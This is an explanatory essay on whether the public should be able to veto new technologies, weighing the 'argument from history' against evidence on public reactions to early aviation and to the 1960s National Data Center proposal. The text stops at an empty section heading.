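# Should the Public Be Able to Veto New Technologies? The Argument from the Internet and Early Aviation

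## What a public veto is, and the argument against it from history

A public veto over a technology is the power of people without technical expertise, or their representatives, to stop its research, construction, deployment or siting. The idea tends to come up when a new technology worries a lot of people, as nuclear power and genetically modified crops did, and as artificial intelligence and its data centers do now. Opponents often argue from history that the world would have no airplanes or computer networks if the public had been able to veto the first ones, and that the public therefore should not have a veto today. Supporters reply that people who have to live with a technology's dangers deserve a say in whether it goes ahead.

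"The public" here means everyone who lacks specialist knowledge of the technology. This includes most legislators, who vote on nuclear reactors and gene editing without being physicists or biologists. A ban passed by a parliament is therefore as much a public veto as one passed by referendum.

### What separates a veto from its neighbors

A public veto differs from consultation in that officials must obey it. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, built a well-known ranking around this difference. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) orders eight ways of involving citizens by how much power each gives them, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation, by survey or public hearing, is on the fourth rung. Arnstein calls it a sham when it is used alone, since nothing obliges officials to act on what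 they hear. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented an already drafted grant proposal to a mostly hostile crowd and asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic, though the vote could not block anything. Citizens first gain the power to block a plan on the sixth rung, where they share decisions with officials. On the seventh, Arnstein describes a "citizen veto" for disputes that negotiation cannot settle.

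Protesters can put pressure on officials but have no authority to block a plan, though protest can win them that authority. Residents of one Philadelphia neighborhood threatened to mobilize against the city's application for federal money, and won the power to hold up any plan until planners had settled disagreements with them. Federal law still left the final veto with the city council. The residents' power and the council's both fit the definition of a public veto, since councillors are mostly laypeople too.

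Whether withheld consent is a veto is more contentious. International standards say that governments should seek the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples before approving projects that affect their lands. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) describes this as a right to influence the outcome, not just to be heard, but holds that arguing over the word "veto" undermines the concept. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Distinguishing consent from veto in an era of reconciliation* argues against using the word because many projects in Canada need both federal and provincial approval, yet nobody describes either government as holding a veto over the other. The word also suggests a more absolute power than the law gives, since Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a government may override a refusal,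 though only in strict circumstances, for instance where it pursues a compelling public objective and has met its duty to consult. By the definition above, withheld consent is a veto only when it stops the project.

Expert safety regulators can also stop projects, but on narrower grounds than a public veto. In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark said that makers of medicines and aircraft usually have to satisfy independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, added that aviation regulators mostly do this piece by piece, checking, for example, that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard. A public veto has no such limits, so voters could reject a data center that had passed every safety inspection. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable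 message*, reported that voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centers out of concern over electricity costs, land use and local control.

People can also refuse a technology by not buying it. In *Good Thing We Don't Have Polls and Votes for Technology* (2016), the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organization, argues that purchases are a better kind of vote than polls because buyers have "skin in the game" and poll respondents do not. But people who decline to buy a technology decide only whether they use it themselves, and someone who never buys a plane ticket may still live under a flight path.

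### Where and how the public can refuse

A veto can apply at four points in the life of a technology:

- Research: in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a temporary halt to some recombinant-DNA experiments, which splice genes from one organism into another.
- Development: the Statement on Superintelligence, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on building AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
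- Deployment: a state could let companies build and test self-driving cars but forbid them to carry passengers on public roads.
- Siting: a town can refuse a data center within its limits while having no objection to one elsewhere.

A refusal takes away more the earlier it comes. A town that turns down a data center leaves the technology intact, but a ban on research may mean that nobody finds out what the technology would have done. Refusals also differ in how long they last. A moratorium has an end date or a stated condition for lifting it, and a permanent ban has neither. Refusing or agreeing at one point need not settle the others. The UN Expert Mechanism, for example, wants consent to be "ongoing", with a new chance to give or withhold it at each phase of a project.

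The simplest form of public veto is a referendum. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, a South African column from early 2026, calls for one on technologies that affect all of humanity, though no existing body could hold such a vote. More commonly, a legislature passes an act. A third form is the citizen panel, usually a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who study a question before deciding it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist and a leading designer of such panels, offers a plan for using them on AI in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. A panel holds a veto only if a law makes its verdict binding; otherwise it is a form of consultation.

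A fourth form is the local vote, and data centers are a current example. On November 3, 2026, American voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans (three in Ohio, one each in California and Florida) and twelve partial ones. The bans count as vetoes, unlike the measures that only expressed opposition. The one exception among the 41 contests, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a vote on whether to require a review of certain developments, which could hinder them but would not by itself block them.

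### Legitimacy and correctness

A decision, or whoever makes it, is legitimate if others have reason to accept the decision even when they think it mistaken. A driver who thinks a speed limit is far too low still has some reason to obey it if an elected council set it, but none if a neighbor painted the sign. Agreement alone does not make a decision legitimate. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur whom the UN Expert Mechanism cites, points out that a "yes" to a decision already made is not consent in the relevant sense. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy comes from fair procedure, good results or something else, but the arguments below depend only on the basic notion.

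A decision is correct if it is the best one, regardless of who made it or how. Even a coin toss can produce a correct decision. If a town votes down a power plant that would only have benefited it, the town has decided incorrectly. Whether the power company had to respect the vote is a separate question, and someone can believe it did while also believing the town decided incorrectly.

### The argument from history

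The FEE essay is one of the bluntest versions of the argument. It begins with an imaginary poll from the 1890s on electric lighting in homes. Perhaps a third of respondents would have expected any good from it, because electricity was notorious for house fires, was a luxury for the rich, and threatened the candle trade. The essay then cites a real poll on self-driving cars, in which 31 percent of Americans thought the cars would improve the experience of driving and 48 percent thought they would not. It contrasts these results with the more than 32,000 people who died on American roads each year. The essay concludes that the country would "probably" have missed the internet, phones and flight, and perhaps even the wheel, if it had settled such matters by polls and legislation.

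Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The public opposed the airplane and the computer network, or would have refused them if anyone had asked.
2. Refusing them would have been a great loss.
3. These cases are typical of new technologies.
4. The public errs about new technologies because it lacks expertise.
5. Only those who are likely to decide well may decide.

Therefore a public veto over new technologies is illegitimate.

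The first premise combines two claims, that people opposed the airplane and that they would have voted it down. The first can be checked against historical records, but the second is a guess about a vote that never took place. The FEE essay, with its imaginary pollsters, relies on that guess. The second premise adds the harm a veto would have done. Together, the premises support a conclusion only about the airplane and the internet.

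The third premise extends the argument from those inventions to the next one. Defenders usually support it by adding more inventions to the list. One reader, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, asked whether any technology had ever had public buy-in at the start, and gave examples from fire and the printing press to television and cellphones. Anderson (2023), in *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?*, reasons from precedent more carefully, comparing the public's hopes and fears about the telegraph in the second half of the nineteenth century with those about AI today. Anderson's conclusion is milder than FEE's. Based on the telegraph, Anderson argues that ethical efforts are more likely to get definite results if they build on the public's positive expectations than if they concentrate on prohibition.

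The fourth premise attributes past refusals of good inventions to public ignorance. If people are just as ignorant about the next invention, they should make the same mistake again. Times Higher Education's *Overcoming the fear of flying with Joe Public as co-pilot* notes that when the public doubts expert assurances about, say, nuclear power or British beef, many scientists blame ignorance, while many sociologists blame mistrust. Prospect's *Safety quacks*, a review of a book on the British mobile-phone scare, goes further and finds deep flaws in the idea that the public should help steer research and risk assessment.

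All four of these premises concern correctness. Even if they were all true, they would show at most that a public veto would have serious downsides. Concluding that a veto would be illegitimate requires the fifth premise, which is not in the FEE essay. The four premises also leave open who does decide well. FEE's answer is buyers in a market. Ball, in the debate with Tegmark, would let developers release what they like so long as they avoid "reckless disregard or gross negligence", and have the courts deal with any damage afterwards.

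An argument easily confused with this one targets the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that regulators should hold a technology back while serious doubts about its safety remain. The online magazine Spiked once asked 40 scientists what the principle would have prevented, and their answers included airplanes, antibiotics and the wheel. The science writer Colin Tudge recounts the survey, with some irritation, in an article that a blog reposted as *Assessing the Risk* (2022). Professor Sir Colin Berry told O'Neill (2004), in *More sorry than safe*, that if everything had to be absolutely safe, planes would never get off the ground. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* also mentions the airplane, and Cambridge Network's *Balancing risks and benefits* mentions the internet. But the precautionary principle is a standard for making decisions, while a public veto concerns who makes them.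 Because experts can be timid and voters reckless, a case against the principle is not yet a case against the veto.

### The argument for a power of refusal

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. People whom a technology exposes to serious risk are entitled to a say in whether it goes ahead.
2. Markets do not give them that say.
3. Experts do not give it to them either.

Therefore society owes them some power of refusal.

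The argument depends on the idea of imposed risk, a chance of harm that one party creates for others who have not agreed to bear it. Tudge's example is skiing, which is clearly more dangerous than eating genetically modified tomatoes, but skiers choose to take that risk. The entitlement in the first premise is often stated more broadly as the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Indigenous consent is a narrower legal model. The UN Expert Mechanism describes a duty to involve people that grows with the impact on them, up to requiring their consent where a project would significantly and directly affect their lives or land. That right to consent is based on the self-determination of peoples, so it does not automatically extend to the general public.

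On this view, markets fall short because they register only the choices of buyers and sellers, while the risk may fall on other people. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains, for example, that AI companies released their chatbots without asking the people who would have to live with the results. Experts also fall short, because although they can estimate how large a risk is, whether it is worth bearing depends on what people value, and expertise in turbines or toxicology gives them no special authority on that question.

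Someone could accept all three premises and still offer the public a hearing instead of a veto. Arnstein answers that participation without a transfer of power lets officials claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) similarly argues that communities need a "power right" to influence AI systems themselves as well as access to them. Even so, "some power of refusal" is a modest conclusion, which leaves open whether the public should exercise that power through a referendum or a local vote, and whether it should extend as far back as research. The argument also does not include the premise that the public will use the power well.

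## What people thought of the airplane between 1903 and the 1940s

The evidence on whether the public opposed the airplane, or would have voted it down, covers the period from the Wright brothers' first powered flight in December 1903 to the short boom in private planes after the Second World War. Popular accounts of the period tend not to distinguish between three groups: scientists, engineers and newspaper editors who doubted that flight was possible or would be of much use; the enormous crowds who came to watch it; and landowners and townspeople who objected to aircraft passing close overhead. The doubts are the most quoted today, but they have little bearing on a veto, because people who think a machine won't work have no reason to ban it.

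### Doubts about whether flight would work

On October 7, 1903, a piloted flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed on its first trial. Two days later, and 69 days before the Wright brothers flew, the New York Times ran an editorial on the prospects for flight. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* quotes the passage that made the editorial famous. The editorial writer estimated that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to fly easily, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. By analogy, mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to produce a machine that really flew.

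On December 10, the Times came closer to asking for a halt. A second editorial, quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), advised Langley against "continuing to waste his time, and the money involved". It objected to the waste and the harm to a great scientist's reputation, not to any danger. The US Army had put $50,000 into the project, which gave the public some leverage, and voters who agreed with the Times might well have cut off Langley's funding. But that would not have stopped the Wrights, who paid for their experiments with money from their bicycle business.

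The best-known scientific argument against flight was based on geometry. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb compared two flying machines, identical except that one was twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much, because weight grows with volume, but it has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the load. In general, the load on each square foot grows in proportion to the machine's length. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a person would need a new metal or a new force.

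The geometry was right, but it left out speed. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice the size can carry its extra load by flying about 41 percent faster. By October 1903 Newcomb was thinking about speed and had found a fresh objection in it. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints, Newcomb pointed out that speed alone keeps an aeroplane up, and asked how its owner could ever stop without falling "a dead mass". (Pilots solved this by touching down while still moving.)

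None of this amounted to opposition. Newcomb thought the desire to fly was inborn and did not expect people to give it up. In his October 1903 article, quoted by Today in Science History, he even conceded that people in the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces to carry them between continents faster than a bird.

Newcomb's 1901 article also answers an early argument similar to the argument from history. Optimists of the time met objections by saying, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." Newcomb replied that nobody in 1800 would have thought to predict the great inventions of the nineteenth century, such as the railway and the telegraph, while people had long sought flight without success. He was wrong about flight, and when the aviator Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York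 Flight* opened by recalling the mistake. His reply still has some force as a point about evidence, because a list of inventions that worked does not show that the next one will.

Once people had seen airplanes fly, skeptics turned from whether flight was possible to whether it would be useful. Smithsonian magazine's *Don't Let Your Money Fly Away* reproduces a warning to investors from the trade journal Engineering News, published in December 1908 and reprinted in the Literary Digest in January 1909. The writer expected air freight to cost dollars or even hundreds of dollars per ton, far more than rail or wagon. The writer also expected passenger flights to remain a sport for the rich and an attraction at county fairs, and infantry to shoot down any military aircraft that came within several miles. The Literary Digest summarized the advice as staying out of the business entirely. This was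 a call for investors to withhold their money from aviation, which is close to the kind of refusal that the Foundation for Economic Education's essay favors over voting. If all investors had followed the advice, the market could have held aviation back without a public vote.

A year later, critics complained that the public liked the airplane too much. Gizmodo quotes an article from The Engineering Magazine of December 1909, two months after Wilbur Wright flew up the Hudson River in New York. The writer called the flight memorable but did not believe the airplane would "ever be a commercial vehicle at all", and complained that in the popular excitement "emotion has run away with reason". In January 1910, after the French pilot Léon Delagrange died in a crash at Bordeaux, the Literary Digest asked whether the airplane belonged in the same class as the tightrope and the loop-the-loop. Neither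 passage contains a proposal to stop anyone from flying. They also fit badly with the argument that lay ignorance causes resistance to good inventions, since here specialists doubted an invention that excited the public.

### Crowds after 1908

For the first few years the public had hardly any opinion of the airplane, because few people knew that one existed. The Wrights let only a handful of people watch at Kitty Hawk, most of them local men who helped to move the machines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, the most accurate eyewitness report of their later flights near Dayton, Ohio, appeared in a beekeeping journal. The Wrights then stopped flying for three years while they sought patents and military contracts, because they were afraid that rivals would steal their methods. Smithsonian magazine's *The Airplane Changed Our Idea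 of the World* recounts that in February 1906 the New York Herald declared them "either fliers or liars". If there had been a referendum in those years, most voters would have thought the airplane imaginary. If they had voted no, disbelief would probably have been the reason, and it is hard to guess how they would have voted had they believed in it.

People suddenly came to believe in the airplane in August 1908, when Wilbur Wright flew near Le Mans, France. Thousands came to watch, and some climbed trees for a better view. Orville's trials at Fort Myer, Virginia, drew tens of thousands later that summer, according to the opening sentence of Joseph Corn's *The Winged Gospel*, as reproduced by Open Library. Louis Blériot's flight across the English Channel the following summer set off massive demonstrations in France and England, according to the historian Robert Wohl's *Republic of the Air*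 (1993). More than 250,000 people attended a ten-day air meet in Los Angeles in January 1910, the same month the *Literary Digest* expressed its doubts.

In the 1920s, Americans coined the phrase "the winged gospel" for their religious enthusiasm about airplanes, which Corn, a Stanford historian, describes in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel*. Believers expected airplanes to end war, because nobody would start one and risk attack from the sky. They also expected airplanes to advance equality, and some women and Black pilots hoped that flying would weaken the discrimination they met on the ground. Believers expected a plane in every garage, too. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, the federal official in charge of civil aviation, promised a metal family plane for $700, about the price of a Pontiac. Manufacturers ridiculed the plan as "all mental", but Corn reports that the public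 greeted it enthusiastically.

These hopes lasted into the 1940s, and if the American public misjudged the airplane, it did so mostly by expecting too much of it. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* (2025) cites one wartime study in which 43.5 percent of professional and business people expected to own a plane, and a 1945 Saturday Evening Post study that forecast three to fifteen million personal planes after the war. Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, far more than in any earlier year, but sales fell by half in both 1947 and 1948.

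A crowd is a poor sample of the public. People who thought the airplane a menace had little reason to travel to Fort Myer, and someone who would pay to see a plane at a fair might not want one flying over their house every night. The surveys have a similar weakness, since business people and professionals could imagine buying an airplane more easily than most people could. So the evidence shows that enthusiasm was widespread and vocal, but not what share of Americans would have voted for aviation in 1910.

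The evidence is also mostly American. *Winged gospels*, an essay on Airminded, a blog about the history of British attitudes to flight, quotes Corn's judgment that in England "anxiety rather than anticipation" marked most public reaction. London newspapers were discussing invasion from the air as early as 1908, a year before Blériot crossed the Channel. *Winged gospels* agrees with the broad contrast, but cautions that research on air warfare turns up mostly the frightening sources, and notes that Britons also followed their own pioneers with enthusiasm. Of all the early reactions, British fear is the most plausible motive for vetoing the airplane, but Britons feared foreign bombers, which a ban on British aircraft would not have stopped.

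### Complaints, and the Kissimmee ordinance

Some people objected to the airplane for reasons unrelated to war. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects past alarms about new technologies, cites a 1928 New York Times report on Americans' growing disdain for the airplane, which the Times compared with earlier doubts about the automobile. According to American Heritage, the public began to lose its fear of flying at about the same time, as planes and engines became more dependable. Both accounts can be true in a large country, and people who are too afraid to fly may still be content to let others do so.

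Kissimmee, Florida, a town of about 2,000 people with no aircraft, made the earliest American attempt to restrict aircraft by law. In 1908 its city attorney, P. A. Vans Agnew, returned from Paris, where aircraft were flying close to buildings, and drafted an ordinance for the town's airspace up to a height of 25 miles. According to Air & Space's *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes*, the ordinance banned flying within ten feet of a street or alley, or within 20 feet of any pavement at more than eight miles per hour. Offenders faced a fine of up to $500 and up to 90 days in the town jail. An old newspaper item in Utah Digital Newspapers, *Model air traffic law*, also lists penalties for frightening cattle and a tax on aircraft based on passenger capacity, with an exemption for freight.

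The restrictions were very mild. The Wrights' first airplane already had an airspeed of 30 miles per hour or more, so the speed limit amounted to a rule against flying airplanes lower than 20 feet over pavement. Above that height there was no speed limit. The ordinance did not forbid anyone to build or own an aircraft or to fly one over the town, and its tax scale for passenger aircraft suggests that the council expected passengers. It also required the council to buy an airplane for the town marshal as soon as practicable. Some residents thought the whole thing was a practical joke on the mayor, but cities and governments in several countries took notice. In 1910, a year before Kissimmee's first airplane arrived, the Washington Post remarked that the only laughable thing about the ordinance was that it had come too early.

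Neither Wohl's essay nor Corn's short history describes a law, a vote or an organized campaign to stop people from developing aircraft. Two short accounts cannot prove that there was none anywhere, but Wohl discusses critics, who objected to the use of aircraft in war, and would probably have mentioned a large movement against flight itself. Public campaigns against a type of civil aircraft came later, with supersonic airliners.

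### Who owned the sky

Landowners had the strongest veto over early aviation. English and American lawyers had long recited a Latin maxim, *cuius est solum, eius est usque ad coelum*, which means that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens. Taken literally, this made every flight a trespass against every owner along the route, any of whom might sue to stop it. That would have been far more obstructive than a public vote, because a majority can approve an air route over the protests of a minority, but under the maxim a single farmer in Kansas could have held up a flight from New York to California.

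In practice courts did not let that happen. The law professor Eric Claeys, in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine*, goes through the main decisions, which together with one act of Congress narrowed the owner's claim over about fifteen years:

- 1922: in *Commonwealth v. Nevin*, Pennsylvania prosecuted an aviator for trespass. The court acquitted, mainly because someone flying overhead could not have had effective notice that the owner below refused entry.
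- 1923: in *Johnson v. Curtiss Northwest Airplane Co.*, a Minnesota court called the maxim "a generality" and preferred to treat the upper air as the common heritage of all. Owners could still sue over nuisances and low flights.
- 1926: Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which gave citizens a public right to fly through "navigable" airspace, meaning the air above whatever minimum safe altitude regulators set.
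- 1930: in *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corp.*, landowners sued to block an Ohio airport before it was fully running. Judge Hahn held that they had never owned the high air, though they had a claim to the lower air that they could effectively possess. Hahn would not issue an order against the airport before it was clear how much annoyance it would cause. On appeal in 1932, a higher court protected the neighbors' use of their land under ordinary nuisance law.
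- 1934: in *Thrasher v. City of Atlanta*, a Georgia court described the maxim as a generalization from old cases about space within reach of actual occupation.
- 1936: in *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport*, a federal appeals court held that owners have only as much of the air as they can use with their land. For takeoffs and landings, which have to pass through that lower air, an owner now had to show actual harm.

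Claeys regards the *Hinman* requirement of harm as indispensable to air travel, because without it owners could routinely have had takeoffs and landings stopped. But Claeys also argues that the landowner's veto was never as absolute as the popular story suggests. Claeys calls that story, in which the old maxim threatened aviation until the Supreme Court rejected it in 1946, a fable. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whom lawyers quoted for the maxim, also listed air among the things that remain in common and that people own only while they use them. And in an 1867 pollution case, a Pennsylvania judge recited the maxim and then held that, in practice, owners have a right only to as much air as they need for their health, comfort and property.

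Claeys defends a theory of property in which rights follow productive use, and picks out the judgments whose reasoning best fits that theory. The legal historian Stuart Banner, whom Claeys quotes, saw more danger and thought that careless lawyers might have ended aviation before it began. Claeys concedes that landowners, airlines and lawyers were in suspense for a time. The danger was real in the sense that nobody could be sure how the courts would rule. When they ruled, they found enough flexibility in existing law to allow airplanes to fly.

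The 1926 act deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about the airplane and the public. By passing it, representatives of the non-expert public decided that aircraft could fly over other people's land. A House report compared this new right to the public's right to navigate rivers, which holds no matter who owns the riverbed. The act was a real decision, unlike the imaginary polls that the argument from history relies on. It cannot show, however, how legislators would have voted in 1903, before they could have seen an airplane fly.

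Thomas Causby and his family raised chickens on 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina, less than half a mile from the end of an airport runway. Military aircraft began using the airport in May 1942. According to *United States v. Causby* (1946), the approved glide path crossed the property at a height of 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. Bombers sometimes blew the old leaves off the trees. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as ten in a day and about 150 in all. The family lost sleep and gave up the business. They sued for payment, arguing that the government had taken their property, but did not ask the courts to ground the bombers. A lower court valued the loss at $2,000.

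The Supreme Court ruled for the family by five votes to two, as the Federalist Society notes. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the maxim "has no place in the modern world". Congress had declared the air a public highway, and without that rule every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. But Douglas held that owners had to control the "immediate reaches" of the air above their land, since otherwise they could not put up a building or even a fence. The government argued that its planes had kept to an approved glide path. Douglas replied that this was not the same as a minimum safe altitude, which for airliners was 500 feet by day and 1,000 by night, so planes at 83 feet were outside the public highway. Under the ruling, flights over private land are a taking of property if they are so low and so frequent that they interfere directly and immediately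 with its use. The Constitution then requires compensation, which the courts measure by what the owner has lost.

The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly established whether the military's use of the Causbys' airspace was temporary or permanent. The ruling therefore did not award them the $2,000.

Madden, a judge in the lower court, had opposed any payment, writing that the first trains frightened cattle and the first tractors frightened chickens, and that the law did not treat those disturbances as wrongs and should not treat airplanes differently. Douglas considered the railroad cases different because trains run next to the neighbors' land, while the bombers flew directly over the Causbys'. Justice Hugo Black agreed with Madden and dissented. Black thought noise and glare justified at most an ordinary damages suit, and feared that a rigid constitutional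 rule would keep Congress from working out better solutions as air traffic grew. Air & Space's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?* reports that Douglas's colleagues had expected a narrower opinion.

After *Causby*, someone under a flight path could not refuse ordinary flights at cruising height or claim payment for them. Owners could still make the government pay if low and frequent flights spoiled their land, and Black's dissent mentions that courts could still issue injunctions against flying. But owners had lost the general power to stop any plane over their land, whether or not it harmed them. That change shows why a technology that has to cross thousands of properties cannot work if each owner can say no. It is much weaker evidence against letting a town or a country decide by vote, because the only national vote in this history helped the airplanes.

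### Attempts to forbid bombing

Governments tried to forbid one use of aircraft before the airplane existed. In December 1898 Russia proposed that the first Hague Peace Conference discuss a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. The conference adopted a five-year moratorium in July 1899. Its text, ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, covers balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", so it would have applied to airplanes too. The moratorium took effect on September 4, 1900 and lapsed on September 4, 1905, according to Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

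The signatories gave up very little. They could still build balloons and fly them over a battlefield as long as they dropped nothing. The promise held only in wars among themselves, and it ended as soon as a non-signatory joined the fighting. In October 1907 a second conference renewed the ban until the close of a third peace conference, which never met (*Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1915). Britain ratified the renewal in November 1909 (UK Treaty Series, *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1910), but France and Germany never signed it, so it restrained nobody when war came in 1914.

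Individual writers also objected to military aircraft. Wohl quotes the British novelist John Galsworthy, who in 1911 deplored "the prostitution of the conquest of the air to the ends of warfare". Galsworthy admired flight itself, and wrote that humanity had heroically mastered the air before filling it with engines of destruction. The Viennese critic Karl Kraus thought people had been clever enough to invent such machines but not intelligent enough to use them properly. Wohl counts both men as exceptions among the writers of their day. Even the air raids of the First World War did not turn people against aviation, because most people pictured the wartime flier as an ace in single combat rather than a bomber over a city.

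Governments made a more ambitious attempt at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. By then fear of bombing was widespread, especially in Britain, where campaigners such as Lord Davies called in the 1930s for an international air force to keep the peace, as Airminded notes. Delegates considered banning bombing and even abolishing military aircraft. A British draft of 1933 would have outlawed bombing except "for police purposes in certain outlying regions", which would have let Britain keep bombing rebels in its empire. Airliners were another obstacle, because an air force could convert them into bombers in wartime. France therefore wanted to put civil aviation under international control, so a ban on one use of the airplane would have meant restricting the others too. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference broke up the next year without a treaty.

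## What people thought of early computer networks

The public had even less opportunity to veto the internet than to veto the airplane. Anyone near Fort Myer in 1908 could watch a plane fly. The ARPANET, the Defense Department network that grew into the internet, connected computers in universities and military laboratories, and for its first few years hardly anyone outside those places knew it existed. But in the 1960s many Americans turned against the National Data Center, a large computer system, before the government could build it. Their reaction is probably the best guide to what people of the time would and would not accept.

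### The National Data Center

The plan began with economists who wanted better access to government statistics. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported in April 1965 that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Taxpayers had paid for all of it, but researchers often could not find out what data existed. The committee proposed a single center that would preserve the data and open it to researchers inside and outside government.

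The Bureau of the Budget, part of the president's office, hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to work out how to do this. In a December 1965 report, Dunn argued that putting all the tapes in one place would not help much unless the center could also match records from different agencies. For example, to find out whether a job-training program raises people's earnings, a researcher has to match the list of trainees with their tax or Social Security records. Matching made the center worth having but also frightening, because a computer that can match records for ten thousand trainees can do the same for one named person.

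Dunn hardly discussed privacy. He later called this "a gigantic oversight" and explained that he had been writing for government statisticians, who took confidentiality for granted. A presidential task force that endorsed the center in October 1966 dealt with privacy in an appendix and left the problem to Congress.

Congress had already taken up the proposed statistical center. A Senate subcommittee questioned Dunn in June 1966, and in July a House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, chaired by Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, held three days of hearings. Kraus reports that the center's supporters could not explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Gallagher accepted that they did not intend to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as pressure grew over the years to add more information about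 individuals. The writer Vance Packard told the subcommittee that if Big Brother ever came to the United States, he might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency".

Paul Baran gave the most technical warning. Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, counts him among the original architects of the internet. Baran testified that connecting many large computer systems with remote access could endanger privacy, but he did not ask Congress to prevent such connections. A blog post, *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), reprints the safeguards he proposed instead. They included simple encryption of sensitive data on communications lines and in storage, random outside audits to catch programmers who had left themselves a "secret door", and automatic alerts to a human operator when a file received an unusual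 number of requests. Baran urged the industry to build in such protections before the government forced it to.

Frank Horton, a Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether a law could require a computer that gave out only statistics. Baran replied that it might be possible if the designers knew every question anyone would later want to ask, but that otherwise they would have to keep the information in raw form. He thought safeguards could make misuse difficult but would not promise a foolproof system, and he agreed with Horton that nobody yet knew enough to protect individuals. His answers undercut the main defense of the center, which was Dunn's argument that a statistical system, unlike an intelligence system, produces totals and not information about individuals. The totals have to come from individual records, and in Baran's account those records would stay in the machine, so Gallagher's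 fear had some technical basis.

Newspapers attacked the plan. The New York Times foresaw an "Orwellian nightmare", the Christian Science Monitor foresaw a "monstrous invasion of privacy", and the Wall Street Journal told Congress to reject it. A nun wrote to her congressman about the "hazardous project". The Daughters of the American Revolution, a society for descendants of American revolutionaries, passed a resolution in 1967 warning of blackmail. *Surveillance Valley* (Levine, 2021) quotes at length an Atlantic article in which the law professor Arthur Miller predicted that satellites and lasers would soon link computers. Miller imagined a person who exchanges Christmas cards with someone under surveillance, acquires a computer entry reading "associates with known criminals", and fails to get a government job without ever finding out why.

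Some people were in favor, including the congressional Joint Economic Committee, which supported a center. Canon Michael Hamilton, preaching at Washington Cathedral in September 1966, said that a tyrant might one day seize the files but that the country should cautiously go ahead. Letters and editorials tend to overrepresent opponents, since people who were happy with the plan had little reason to write to Congress, whereas the crowds at early air shows tended to overrepresent supporters. The letters and editorials show that the opposition was fierce and came from many directions, but not that most Americans shared it.

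The Bureau of the Budget made concessions gradually. In February 1967 its director agreed that the center would hold only statistical summaries and samples, which would have kept it from having a file on everyone. An official began drafting a bill later that year, but nobody introduced it. In the spring of 1968 a new director promised Gallagher that Congress would see a concrete plan before anything happened, and added that other work would probably delay the plan. That August Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had fully explored technical ways to protect privacy. By 1970, under a new president, the budget office had stopped working on the idea.

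The proposal for a National Data Center failed without a vote. The Commerce Department's general counsel had advised that the government could set up the center within the department without new legislation. But once the budget office had promised to go to Congress first, legislators had a veto in practice, and they never needed to use it formally. The subcommittee's request was closer to a moratorium than a ban, because it stated a condition for going ahead.

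This is the best evidence for the claim that the public would have refused the internet, because experts wanted a computer system, laypeople and their representatives objected, and the government gave it up. But the objectors opposed pooling the government's records on named people. The House subcommittee's final report, which Holt quotes, said that computerized databases "hold great promise" if they come with protections for freedom. Some critics, including Miller, also feared the connections between computers, because of what officials might send over them.

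### What the refusal stopped

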